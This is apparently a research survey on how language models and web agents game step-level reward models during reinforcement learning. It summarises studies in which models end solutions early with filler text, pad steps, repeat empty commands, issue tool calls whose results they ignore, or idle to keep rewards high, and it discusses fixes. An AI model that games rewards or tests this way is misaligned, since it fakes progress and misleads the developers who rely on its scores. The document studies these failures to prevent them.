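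Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one and drops the last step's score, since the final answer already has its own reward. For a solution of $K$ steps:

$$r^{\text{Delta}}_k=\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & \text{if } k<K-1\\ r_k & \text{if } k=K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k=K\end{cases}$$

With Delta, the total is the first step's score plus the reward for the answer, however many steps come between. Delta looks like potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction. It does not preserve the best policy, because a solution with a better-scoring first step keeps an advantage.

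Delta also leaves a small incentive to add steps. Gao and colleagues show that each step before the last gets credit for its own score plus the outcome, while the last step gets credit only for the outcome. Adding a plausible step therefore earns slightly more than finishing immediately, if the answer turns out the same. This extra credit does not accumulate across steps, and in their experiments it was at most a fifth of the reward for a correct answer.

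Both rules prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. Training with Clip and Delta together reached 31.4 percent, less than a point above training on correct answers alone. Across six models, the combination changed MATH accuracy by -0.4 to +0.9 points when the model always chose its most likely next word, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when it sampled its answers.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

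Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum in a method called PURE. Researchers who use step reward models to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest-scoring step, and Cheng and colleagues wanted training to match. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

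The steps that led to the worst one share the blame for it, and later steps get no credit or blame. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that weights low scores heavily:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

At their setting of $T=0.1$, the six scores from the login example combine to about 0.21, close to the true minimum of 0.2.

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on mathematics problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the sum of step scores, training collapsed at the 25th model update. By the 80th, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent. They explain the collapse with a solution that has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. The sum strongly reinforced the planning and discouraged the calculation, so the model learned to plan without solving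 anything. A web agent could similarly learn to compare restaurants without booking one.

With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates. The best saved version of the model, trained without any correct answers, reached 49.3 percent, about the same as the 48.3 percent from training on correct answers alone. But at update 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the step rewards kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied only on the reward model.

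The model had stopped attempting the problems and instead wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right, so a step's score doesn't depend on whether anything follows it. It gave these openings high scores, and ending there meant no later step could be scored as bad. This is an extreme case of stopping before the login. A web agent could do the same if the action that ends an attempt gets a good score.

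Short solutions can also come from the choice of baseline, the average that training subtracts to decide whether a score is good. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average step score from every step, solutions with more steps lost more. With a baseline of 0.1, five steps lose 0.5 and one step loses 0.1. The model learned to put its entire solution into one step. This behaviour is less likely in web agents, which usually can't combine five clicks into one action.

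Checking a tenth of the problems against correct answers prevented the late collapse in the main experiment and raised the average to 53.3 percent. Most of the gain over training on correct answers alone came from one benchmark, AMC23. Across the other four benchmarks, the difference was less than a point for this model, but more than three points for each of the other two models.

In another run with these checks but with the step rewards doubled, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. The repetitive solutions passed the answer check, and the reward model's training data contained no such text. Using the minimum step score doesn't prevent this, because repeated steps don't lower the reward unless one of them scores badly.

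The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists taking too many steps and taking too few among the known ways that models exploit step rewards.

### Applying the shaping guarantee to reward models

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, a short paper from North Carolina State University, bring the older theory to step reward models. Their simpler method subtracts the attempt's own average score from every step:

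$$F'_t=F_t-\bar F$$

The adjusted scores always add up to zero, so each attempt's total equals its outcome reward. The booking earns 1 and the circling attempt earns 0. The other method, ADOPS, changes scores only where necessary. It lowers a failed attempt's step rewards just enough to keep its total below a successful attempt's, and raises a successful attempt's step rewards if they fall short of the best available.

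They tested both new methods on about 84,000 stored answers to 5,750 questions, with each line of reasoning labelled 1 for good or -1 for poor. They scored each answer by adding up its labels, plus a bonus if it was correct, and found the highest-scoring answer to each question. With the original labels, about three in ten of these top answers were wrong, though this may include questions with no correct stored answer. Delta reduced the share to about two in ten. Neither new method ever gave a wrong answer the highest score.

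The averaging method's perfect result follows from the formula, because the step scores cancel out of the total. Forbes and colleagues report no training run. The data therefore show an incentive to game the original labels, but not whether a model would learn to exploit it or how well a model would learn under the new rules.

The guarantee may also be weaker in practice, depending on how training assigns credit. Suppose four steps score 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Subtracting the average of 0.7 gives adjusted scores of -0.2, -0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. These sum to zero, but a method that credits each step with the sum of its own adjusted score and all later ones gives the third step 0.4. If the last two steps are padding, training can still reinforce them.

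### Promise and progress in agents

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, apply a related idea to agents. As mentioned earlier, their reward model estimates how likely a step is to lead to success. They call this the step's promise, written $Q(s_t,a_t)$ for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. They also train the model to predict progress, the change in promise since the previous step:

$$A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

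Xi and colleagues describe an agent that must log in before it can post a comment, even though opening the login page takes it away from the comment box. A reward model that predicts eventual success can give credit for this step, while one that rewards closeness to the target page may not. If the predictions are accurate, circling between restaurants also produces no net progress.

Whether this prevents gaming depends on how training uses the scores. Xi and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on two text-based games, one about moving objects around a grid and the other about crafting items. They used the predicted score at the final step as the reward for the whole attempt instead of adding up progress. That rule removes the reward for circling, but an agent can still score well by ending in a state that the reward model overrates. Their agents improved more steadily than agents trained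 with two other kinds of reward model. Xi and colleagues didn't check whether the reward rose faster than success in the games, or look for behaviour that exploited the scores.

Xi and colleagues' closest evidence from web tasks comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop, where they used the reward model only to choose among candidate actions at run time. When they widened the search from 4 partial attempts with 4 candidates each to 8 partial attempts with 8 candidates each, success with AgentPRM rose from 72.5 to 76.0 percent. With a reward model that predicted value but not progress, success fell from 59.0 to 54.5 percent. AgentPRM was therefore more robust to wider search on these 100 shopping tasks, but the researchers did not train a WebShop agent on its scores.

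## Why can a small step reward still take over training?

A developer who doesn't fully trust a step reward model can give its scores a small weight, so that finishing the task is worth far more than any run of high-scoring steps. With GRPO, this protection can fail completely. GRPO divides the reward differences within a group of attempts by their standard deviation. When every attempt fails, only the step scores differ, so the division cancels their weight. The most detailed evidence of the damage comes from a text game and a simulated shop. In both, a fixed program computed the step reward, so the results apply only partly to learned judges.

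### When every attempt in a group fails

Suppose the restaurant agent attempts the same booking several times. Attempt $i$ earns an outcome reward $O_i$ of 1 or 0, plus the total of its step scores $s_i$ multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$R_i=O_i+\lambda s_i,\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R+\epsilon}$$

The second formula is GRPO's advantage, where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, the outcome rewards are all 0. The average is then $\lambda\bar s$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_s$, so the weight appears in both halves of the fraction:

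$$A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s+\epsilon}\approx\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, derived this result for agents that take many steps. Take four failed bookings with step totals of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. Their average is 0.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.374, which gives these advantages:

| Step total | Divided, weight 0.1 | Divided, weight 0.01 | Not divided, weight 0.1 | Not divided, weight 0.01 |
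|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1.07 | -1.07 | -0.04 | -0.004 |
| 0.2 | -0.53 | -0.53 | -0.02 | -0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

With outcome rewards alone, one success in a group with three failures has an advantage of 1.73. The failed attempt with the highest step score gets almost as much reinforcement as a real booking would, even when the step reward has a weight of only 0.01. If that attempt scored well by reopening restaurant pages, training will strongly encourage the agent to keep reopening them.

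A small weight does limit the step reward's influence in groups that include both successes and failures. If the second attempt had succeeded, its advantage at a weight of 0.1 would be 1.73, and all three failures would have negative advantages. But mixed groups can be rare early in training. An agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time on every task will fail every attempt in 66 percent of groups of four and 43 percent of groups of eight. If the agent instead averages 10 percent across some easy tasks and some nearly impossible ones, groups without a success are even more common.

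Making the weight even smaller doesn't help much. Wang's software sets $\epsilon$ to one millionth, so the weight in this example would have to drop to about three millionths before the advantages halved. The cancellation is weaker if another reward, such as a penalty for invalid clicks, also varies among the failures. But if the penalty varies much more than the step reward, the division magnifies the penalty instead.

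Learned judges add another problem because they can give nearly identical attempts slightly different scores. After subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 become advantages of -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, even if the differences are pure noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this effect for learned scores of written answers. Removing the division by the standard deviation improved the answers there, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

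Step rewards could also help most in groups without a success, because outcome rewards provide no training signal there. *RLVP* (2026) therefore keeps these groups and looks for dense signals that differ between the failed attempts. Whether this helps depends on how well the step scores rank failures by real progress, because training also magnifies differences that don't reflect progress, such as the number of pages visited.

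### The agent that stayed where nothing changed

Wang tested the effect in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The agent had up to 50 steps per game and earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. Before each action, it also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program compared the prediction with what the agent then observed and gave it an accuracy $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The step reward was the change in accuracy:

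$$r_t=0.1\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$$

As with the change rule in the previous section, the intermediate terms cancel when the step rewards are added up, so they could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. But the software normalized each step's reward rather than the total. It compared each one with the rewards for all the other steps in the group's four attempts, up to 200 in all, and divided by their standard deviation. The weight cancels for the same reason as before, and a larger pool allows more extreme advantages. With four values, no advantage can exceed 1.5 or 1.7, depending on the version of the standard deviation, but with 200 the limit is about 14. In groups without a success, Wang measured advantages as large as 5 to 9 in either direction.

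All three models' success rates fell to zero, the 1.7B model's at the 30th update, the 8B model's at the 65th, and the 4B model's at the 85th. The 4B model's rate had risen to 34.4 percent after 25 updates and began to fall at about the 45th. By the end, each model predicted its observations with an accuracy of 1.0, but used all 50 steps and won no games.

Wang replayed 12 games with the collapsed 1.7B model and 12 with a healthy model of the same size. The collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per game, against 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time, against 21 percent. Only 0.5 percent of its actions were invalid, against 17.3 percent, so a developer who checked only for valid actions would have preferred it. The collapsed model probably behaved this way because a new location makes the next observation harder to predict, which lowers its accuracy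 and its reward, while repeating an action that changes nothing keeps the next observation easy to predict. The paper is named after an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't sit in a dark room forever.

The collapse reinforces itself because an agent that explores less succeeds less often, which leaves more groups without a success and gives the prediction reward more influence over training. In a run with eight attempts per group, the share of groups without a success rose from between 50 and 60 percent to 100 percent. Neither larger groups nor lowering the weight to 0.03 or 0.01 prevented this. The model with 16 attempts per group reached zero slightly earlier than the one with four.

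Removing the division stopped the prediction reward from taking over training. The 4B model then averaged 51.6 percent success over the last six checks during training, compared with 49.5 percent for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. But a model trained without either the division or the prediction reward reached 52.6 percent, so the prediction reward no longer did harm, but it didn't help either. On a larger test of 140 games, the two models trained without the division scored 52.9 percent with the prediction reward and 57.9 percent without it, a difference within the margin of error.

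Skipping every group without a success also prevented the collapse, but the success rate reached only 39.6 percent. This filter has to check the task outcome. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) points out that a filter that looks for differences in total reward can let these groups through, because their step rewards differ even though every attempt failed.

The timing of a fix also matters. Wang removed the division after a model had already collapsed, and the model won no games in 50 further updates. By then its predictions were always right and its attempts always failed, so neither reward provided a training signal. Reducing the weight to zero early in training, before success began to fall, avoided the collapse.

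### A correct signal can still be gamed

The program that checked the predictions didn't make the false positives that learned judges make, because the agent did predict what it would observe, so a more accurate reward model would not have helped. The agent could get better at predicting without doing the task, and GRPO gave the prediction reward influence far out of proportion to its weight. *PRPO* (2026) similarly concludes that training on step rewards alone is unsafe with relative advantages, even if the estimates are perfect.

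Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers that varied by the same amount. Success fell to 23.4 percent but never to zero. Magnified noise interferes with learning, whereas an agent can learn to increase a magnified reward that it controls. The comparison therefore supports calling the original collapse gaming.

The study has one author, and most of its configurations were run only once, though the 4B collapse appeared in two runs. All the main comparisons use Qwen3 models and about a quarter of the usual amount of ALFWorld training. The algebra holds for any step reward, but the speed and severity of the collapse may differ in other setups.

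The same effect appeared in WebShop, the simulated online shop from the previous section, which is closer to the work web agents do. With the prediction reward, success fell from 60.4 to 1.0 percent on a small catalogue and from 29.2 to 0.5 percent on the full one. Removing the division raised success on the small catalogue to 59.4 percent. WebShop gives partial credit for a purchase that matches some of the request, so its groups rarely have identical outcomes. The step reward can apparently take over training whenever outcome differences are small, even if they aren't zero.

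The collapse also depends on the training algorithm. In Wang's experiments, training collapsed with GiGPO, the GRPO relative that ClawGUI uses, but not with three algorithms that don't divide by a group's standard deviation. But ClawGUI's phone agent did slightly better with a judge's step scores, so GiGPO with step rewards doesn't always fail.

### Normalizing the two rewards separately

Plain addition, where training adds the rewards and then normalizes the sum, loses information even when some attempts succeed. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two attempts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one attempt earns nothing, GRPO's advantages are -0.71 and 0.71 whether the other attempt earns one reward or both.

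Their alternative normalizes each reward within the group before weighting and adding:

$$A_i=w_O\,\frac{O_i-\bar O}{\sigma_O}+w_S\,\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

In a group without a success, the first term is zero and the weight $w_S$ still applies to the second. The four failed bookings have advantages of -0.107, -0.053, 0 and 0.160 at a weight of 0.1, and a tenth of those values at 0.01. Normalization still scales tiny differences between step totals up to a standard size, but the weight now limits that size. GDPO then normalizes the combined advantages again across the whole batch of tasks. If no attempt in the batch succeeds, this second normalization cancels the weight again.

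Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model to call tools, with one reward for matching the correct calls and another for using the required format. Across five runs, GDPO typically ended with higher scores than GRPO on both rewards. Removing the division from GRPO gave similar gains in correctness but did not teach the model the format.

This conflicts with Wang's results, where removing the division worked and separate normalization did not. With the prediction reward normalized separately, two 4B models scored 27.9 and 32.1 percent on the 140-game test, while three models without the reward averaged 44.1 percent. One explanation is that Liu and colleagues wanted the model to satisfy both rewards, so pushing it harder towards the correct format helped. Accurate predictions were only supposed to help Wang's agent win, and pushing it harder towards them made it focus less on winning.

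Shang and colleagues also normalize outcomes and step scores separately, and their desktop agent improved. Because they divide the step scores by a standard deviation before applying the half weight, the scores strongly influence training when every attempt fails. But their judge rates contribution to the task, which is much closer to the goal than prediction accuracy is. That may explain the different result, though nobody has compared the two signals with the same agent and tasks.

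Liu and colleagues found that weights can also fail because a model may keep maximizing the easier reward, even when the harder one has a larger weight. They recommend giving the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold. For the restaurant agent, this would mean rewarding steps only when the booking succeeds. The agent would get no reward for circling without booking, but it would also learn nothing from failed attempts that made real progress.

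### Making the outcome decide the sign

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks*, keep step rewards in failed attempts but never let them be positive. Their method, PPR, trains search agents to answer questions with the help of Wikipedia. A learned judge scores each step $\hat r_t$ from 0 to 1, using principles such as whether the search query suits the question. The outcome reward $r_o$ is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A rule called ReNorm combines them:

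$$r_t=\hat r_t+r_o-1$$

A step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if the answer is right and -0.1 if it is wrong. In the restaurant example, each step of circling in a failed attempt would get -0.4 instead of 0.6.

A 3B Qwen2.5 model trained with ReNorm answered an average of 49.1 percent of questions correctly across three question sets. Adding the total of the step scores to the outcome reward gave 44.6 percent, and rescaling that total to the size of the outcome reward gave 43.6 percent. Using the raw step scores gave only 38.4 percent. Search-R1, which trains on outcomes alone, averaged 42.9 percent, so adding the step total did no worse than leaving out the step rewards.

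Xu and colleagues trained with PPO, which estimates advantages with a second model and does not divide by a group's standard deviation. Wang's agent trained with PPO without collapsing, but several of Xu and colleagues' runs with other judges or combination rules collapsed or became unstable, so avoiding the division is not enough to make training stable. Step rewards may not be the only cause of the instability, because the run with outcome rewards alone was also unstable.

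The judge labelled 61.3 percent of steps correctly on Xu and colleagues' own test, only slightly better than the 59.0 percent for the model it came from. But it produced scores in the required format more reliably. The general models they tried as judges often failed to do this, which left the agent with wrong or missing rewards.

ReNorm has a flaw that these experiments were unlikely to reveal. In a successful attempt every step earns a positive reward, so an agent that takes ten unnecessary steps at 0.6 each before booking a table earns 6 more than one that books directly. In a failed attempt every extra step lowers the total reward, which encourages the agent to give up early. Xu and colleagues limited their agents to two or three turns per question, and the 3B agent settled on a single search. A web agent with 50 steps could add far more unnecessary steps to a successful attempt.

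### Setting step rewards by what predicts success

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) changed the step rewards themselves in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They trained customer service agents on airline tasks from Tau-Bench, where a simulated customer asks for bookings or changes. An agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state, so the benchmark measures true success.

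Their first design gave 1.0 for a tool call that matched a list of correct calls, 0.3 for any lookup, and 0.1 for other calls that changed the database, with small penalties for errors and duplicates. Training normalized the rewards at each turn and the outcome separately. The advantage of turn $k$ in attempt $i$ added the step advantages from that turn onwards to the outcome advantage:

$$A_{i,k}=\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}A^{\text{step}}_{i,l}+A^{\text{outcome}}_i$$

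A 30B model succeeded on 58.0 percent of tasks before training, 68.0 percent after training on outcomes alone, and 54.0 percent after training with these step rewards. For a 4B model, the figures were 63.8, 64.6 and 57.3 percent.

The step reward was supposed to encourage lookups, and their step advantage averaged 0.05. Once training added the outcome advantage, the average fell to -0.65, so the agent learned to avoid lookups that it often needed. These advantages don't support reading the behavior as gaming, though it looks like it. The outcome overwhelmed the step reward, which is the reverse of Wang's problem.

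Most of the 14-point gap may have nothing to do with rewards. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70 percent of it to a lower learning rate, 25 percent to step rewards that spread training over unimportant turns, and only 5 percent to advantages that pointed the wrong way. They report no run that used the first design's rewards with the same training settings as the outcome-only run. The headline claim that badly designed step rewards lower performance by up to 14 points is therefore much too strong.

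Their remedy, iterative reward calibration, sets the reward for each type of action $c$ from its correlation $\rho_c$ with success in recent attempts:

$$r_c=\begin{cases}\alpha\rho_c & \text{if } |\rho_c|>\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\delta$ is a minimum correlation. Lookups were about equally common in successful and failed attempts, so their reward dropped from 0.3 to 0. The reward for calls that changed the database without matching a correct call went from 0.1 to -0.1. The developers then check that each type of action has an advantage with the intended sign, and repeat the process if any type doesn't.

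They also changed how the rewards combine:

$$G_{i,k}=r_{i,k}+\gamma r_{i,k+1}+\dots+\gamma^{K-k}O_i,\qquad A_{i,k}=\frac{G_{i,k}-\bar G}{\sigma_G}+0.3\,A^{\text{outcome}}_i$$

Training adds up the rewards from turn $k$ onwards to get $G_{i,k}$, then normalizes it within the group. The discount $\gamma=0.9$ reduces the outcome's influence on early turns, and the factor of 0.3 limits the separate outcome term. Because of the normalization, lowering all the step rewards together would not limit their influence in a group without a success.

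With calibrated step rewards, the 30B model reached 69.5 percent and the 4B model 66.7 percent, which are 1.5 and 2.1 points higher than with outcome rewards alone. These gains amount to three to four conversations out of 200, too few to establish that the calibrated step rewards helped. Another 4B run with calibrated rewards used the same learning rate and training length as the outcome-only run and reached 62.0 percent, 2.6 points below it.

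Calibration removes one obvious incentive to game the reward, because an agent can no longer earn reward by checking availability and ignoring the answer. But the correlations were measured on the agent before it trained on the new rewards, and training can change them. Modecrua and colleagues plan to recalculate them automatically during training. Their scheme also needs a list of correct tool calls for each task, which developers rarely have for open websites where several routes lead to the same booking.

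## Do agents learn to make tool calls and page visits that do no work?

At least one agent has learned to make tool calls that do no work. During training on software tasks, with a model judge supplying part of the reward, it repeated more and more commands that changed nothing. The evidence for web agents is weaker. They waste many steps before any training, so step rewards may not be the cause, and the web studies mostly show ways to reduce the waste.

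### Empty commands in software tasks

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, made the most direct measurement. They trained agents to fix bugs and do other work by typing commands. The agent first explores the problem and writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and checking the fix. Another language model translates the plan into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and states what must be true at the end of each stage. A model then sorts the agent's steps into these stages. Training combines three scores:

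- The outcome reward is 1 if the finished work passes its tests and -1 if it doesn't.
- The stage reward is 1 if a stage met its conditions and -1 if it didn't. Code checks some conditions, and a model judge decides those that need interpretation, such as whether a change addresses the cause of the bug.
- The tool-call penalty is -1 for a step that matches a list of empty actions and 0 for any other step.

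Every step in a stage gets the same score, so the stage reward is coarser than a step reward, but it depends on a model judge in much the same way. Wang and colleagues added the penalty because they expected the agent to game that judge. For example, if a stage calls for several attempts to fix and retest, the agent could run the same test several times without changing anything in between.

The six entries on the list are a command run for the third time in a row, a command rerun within a stage when nothing has changed since, a command that does nothing or only waits, a command that only prints fixed text, a script that only prints fixed text, and a step with no command, unless it is the last step.

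Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters for 30 updates, once with the penalty and once without. Without it, the agent issued 66.8 percent more repeated commands than the untrained model and made 18.7 percent more tool calls than the agent trained with the penalty. It solved 49.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests that check each fix, compared with 56.0 percent for the penalized agent. The unpenalized agent printed fixed text and reread the same files, which filled up the limited text it could keep in view, while the penalized agent almost never did either.

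The agent that learned empty commands still improved by about 5 points over the untrained model, which had solved 44.0 percent. The gaming apparently lowered its score by 6.6 points, but this was visible only by comparison with a second training run because the agent was also making real gains as the gaming grew.

GRPO with outcome rewards alone can also reinforce useless steps, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often an agent trained that way repeats itself. They blame the judge, which is plausible, but they base this on what they saw the agent do and not on a controlled comparison. They also made their comparison with only one model and give the increases as percentages without counts.

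The judge's low average error rate evidently didn't prevent the gaming. A stronger model reviewed 5,912 of the judge's stage verdicts and disagreed with 4.84 percent of them. The researchers checked 60 of these reviews themselves and found no errors.

### A penalty that never pays out

An agent can farm a reward only if some action increases it. The tool-call penalty is at most 0, and ordinary steps already get 0, so the agent can't gain anything from it by taking extra steps. But an agent could farm a bonus for each new command by inventing pointless ones.

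Wang and colleagues also cap the stage reward. They multiply it by 0.5 in successful attempts and 0.2 in failed ones, then add it to the outcome reward. A step on the list of empty actions gets this total or -1, whichever is lower:

| Attempt | Stage | Ordinary step | Empty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Passes | 1.5 | -1 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.5 | -1 |
| Fails | Passes | -0.8 | -1 |
| Fails | Fails | -1.2 | -1.2 |

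With these weights, an ordinary step in a successful attempt scores higher than one in a failed attempt, whatever the judge decides. The stage reward and the penalty apply only to groups in which every attempt fails or at least 75 percent succeed, because outcome rewards provide the least stable training signal there. In all other groups, each step gets only the outcome reward, so an empty command in a successful attempt gets the same reward as the fix.

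The cap gives little protection when every attempt fails, because training divides by the standard deviation and the small weight cancels, as the previous section explained. Suppose two failed attempts each spend five steps on checking the fix. In one, the judge fails the stage, so all five steps score -1.2. In the other, the agent reruns a test twice without changing anything, which misleads the judge into passing the stage. The three ordinary steps score -0.8 and the two reruns score -1. The average over all ten steps is -1.04, so the reruns get an advantage of 0.23 and training would still encourage them slightly, even though each was penalized. Without the penalty, their advantage would be 1.0.

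The penalty probably has most of its effect in groups where the agent usually succeeds. In those groups, an empty command can lower a step's score from 1.5 to -1.

The larger weakness is that an agent can switch to empty actions that aren't on the list. It could open a different irrelevant file each time, or add a blank line to a file before each rerun so that something has changed. A web agent has even more options, such as opening a new restaurant page each time or filling in another optional field, neither of which is a repeat. Wang and colleagues saw almost none of the listed actions after training with the penalty, but that count excludes unlisted ones. The higher success rate and the smaller number of tool calls are better evidence that the agent hadn't just switched to other empty actions.

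### Tool calls made for show

A program can easily find a repeated command because the text is the same. A sensible call whose result the agent ignores, like the restaurant agent's check for free tables, is harder to spot. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls ignoring results this way tool-call hacking. The paper studies research agents, which answer questions by searching the web, opening pages and querying other sources. Such an agent can earn a high reward for correct answers in the required format, even when its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return.

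Ma and colleagues looked for two signs of idle tool calls in DeepResearcher, an existing research agent: the agent uses the same tool whatever the question, and altering a tool's results doesn't change its reasoning or answer. DeepResearcher's training rewarded only the format and the final answer, so agents can learn idle calls without any step reward. A model that already knows an answer can run a search, ignore the results and still succeed, and training then reinforces the search along with everything else it did. This isn't strictly gaming a step reward, though a step reward for well-formed calls would add to the incentive.

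To measure how widely an agent spreads its calls over $K$ tools, Ma and colleagues used normalized entropy, where $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$:

$$\tilde H=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i}{\log K}$$

One measure of how evenly an agent spreads its calls across tools is 0 if it uses a single tool and 1 if it uses all of them equally. When DeepResearcher was retrained with a larger set of tools, it scored about 0.2, with 94.6 percent of its calls going to web search and 3.2 percent to opening pages. Its score had fallen over the course of training. This doesn't prove that the agent ignored its results, because the short extracts on a search page can answer many simple questions.

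In their other, more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text that a tool returned with the single word "content". DeepResearcher continued reasoning as if it had found the information. The agent they trained with their own method noted that the result didn't help and tried another tool. They print one example and describe the contrast as consistent across questions, but they don't count how often either agent ignored a result.

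Their method requires the agent to begin each new round of reasoning by stating whether the last result was helpful. If it was, the agent must cite the passages it relied on by their identification numbers. A citation score of 1 or -1 checks that the statement is well formed and that the cited passages exist. An agent could farm this score by citing anything the tool returned, so another score tests whether the statement depends on the text. Training alters the tool's result and measures how the probability of answering "yes, helpful" changes from $q$ to $q'$:

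$$R_{\text{evidence}}=\begin{cases} q-q' & \text{if the agent answered yes}\\ q'-q & \text{if the agent answered no}\end{cases}$$

If the agent calls a result helpful, training replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic, which should lower the probability that the agent calls the result helpful. If the agent calls it unhelpful, training replaces one passage with text that looks relevant, which should raise that probability. Suppose the restaurant agent learns that 7 pm is full and calls this helpful with a probability of 0.9. Training then swaps the answer for a passage about bicycle repair. If the probability drops to 0.2, the agent earns 0.7. If the agent calls every result helpful, the probability stays at 0.9 and it earns nothing. Ma and colleagues tested one step per attempt this way in their main experiments.

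The test checks what the agent says about a result but not what it does next. The restaurant agent could recognize that the answer was helpful and still keep requesting 7 pm. A third score partly addresses this by having a model judge whether the cited passages support the final answer. As a side effect, training on the test rewards the agent for trusting text that merely looks relevant, because a model writes the relevant-looking passages and they need not be true.

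The new agent gave better answers than DeepResearcher did with the same tools. Across seven sets of questions, a model judge accepted an average of 67.4 percent of its answers, against 60.2 percent of DeepResearcher's. Its score for word overlap with the reference answers, which requires no judge, was 4.6 points higher. When Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool on a set of medical questions, DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while their agent's fell from 45.6 to 43.9. They had also trained their agent to imitate GPT-5's research before reinforcement learning, so the new rewards may not explain the whole gain. They didn't count how often the agent ignored the results of its calls, so better answers are only indirect evidence that it made fewer useless ones.

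### Circling between pages

In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) counted wasted steps on real websites. They merged several attempts at each task into a tree, combining visits to the same page into a single point. They treated two visits as the same page if the web addresses matched, apart from unimportant details, and either the screenshots were identical or the agent had taken the same effective actions since the address last changed. An action that returned the agent to an earlier page got a penalty of 1.

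The penalty is one part of each step's score. A step also earns 1 point if a vision-language model confirms that the action worked, 1 point if its format is valid, and a progress score multiplied by a weight between 2 and 5. When recorded attempts took different actions from the same page, training makes the higher-scoring action more likely.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites, and on 50 shopping tasks from the Chinese site Taobao. KTO-Tree, one of the methods they compared, learns from labels that mark single steps as good or bad. These labels also come from the tree.

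| Training | Success, Mind2Web (%) | Redundant steps, Mind2Web | Success, Taobao (%) | Redundant steps, Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 3.31 of 12.79 | 36.7 | 4.95 of 14.28 |
| Imitation only | 31.8 | 2.76 of 11.73 | 70.3 | 1.26 of 9.73 |
| KTO-Tree | 34.4 | 2.42 of 10.98 | 77.6 | 1.08 of 8.97 |
| TGPO | 38.4 | 2.52 of 10.71 | 78.6 | 0.97 of 8.66 |

About 26 percent of the untrained models' steps on Mind2Web and 35 percent on Taobao were redundant. No step reward had taught them this, so a count of redundant steps after training means little without a count from before. The table also shows that imitation training, which came before TGPO and its loop penalty, accounts for about 70 percent of the reduction in redundant steps on Mind2Web and 93 percent on Taobao. Chen and colleagues did not train a version of TGPO without the penalty, so its share of the remaining reduction is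 unknown.

TGPO also learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts. The agent can't try something new during training and get rewarded for it, so it has less chance to discover a loophole than an agent that trains on live pages.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpAgent*, did train an agent on live websites. Like the tool-call penalty, their step reward is never positive. A program goes through these checks in order and stops at the first one that applies:

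1. If the action failed to run, the step gets a small penalty, such as -0.001.
2. If the web address changed, the step gets 0.
3. If the action landed on a button, link or field, the step gets 0.
4. If the screen looks exactly the same as before, the step gets the penalty.
5. Otherwise, a vision-language model compares the screenshots from before and after. The step gets 0 if the model sees progress and the penalty if it doesn't.

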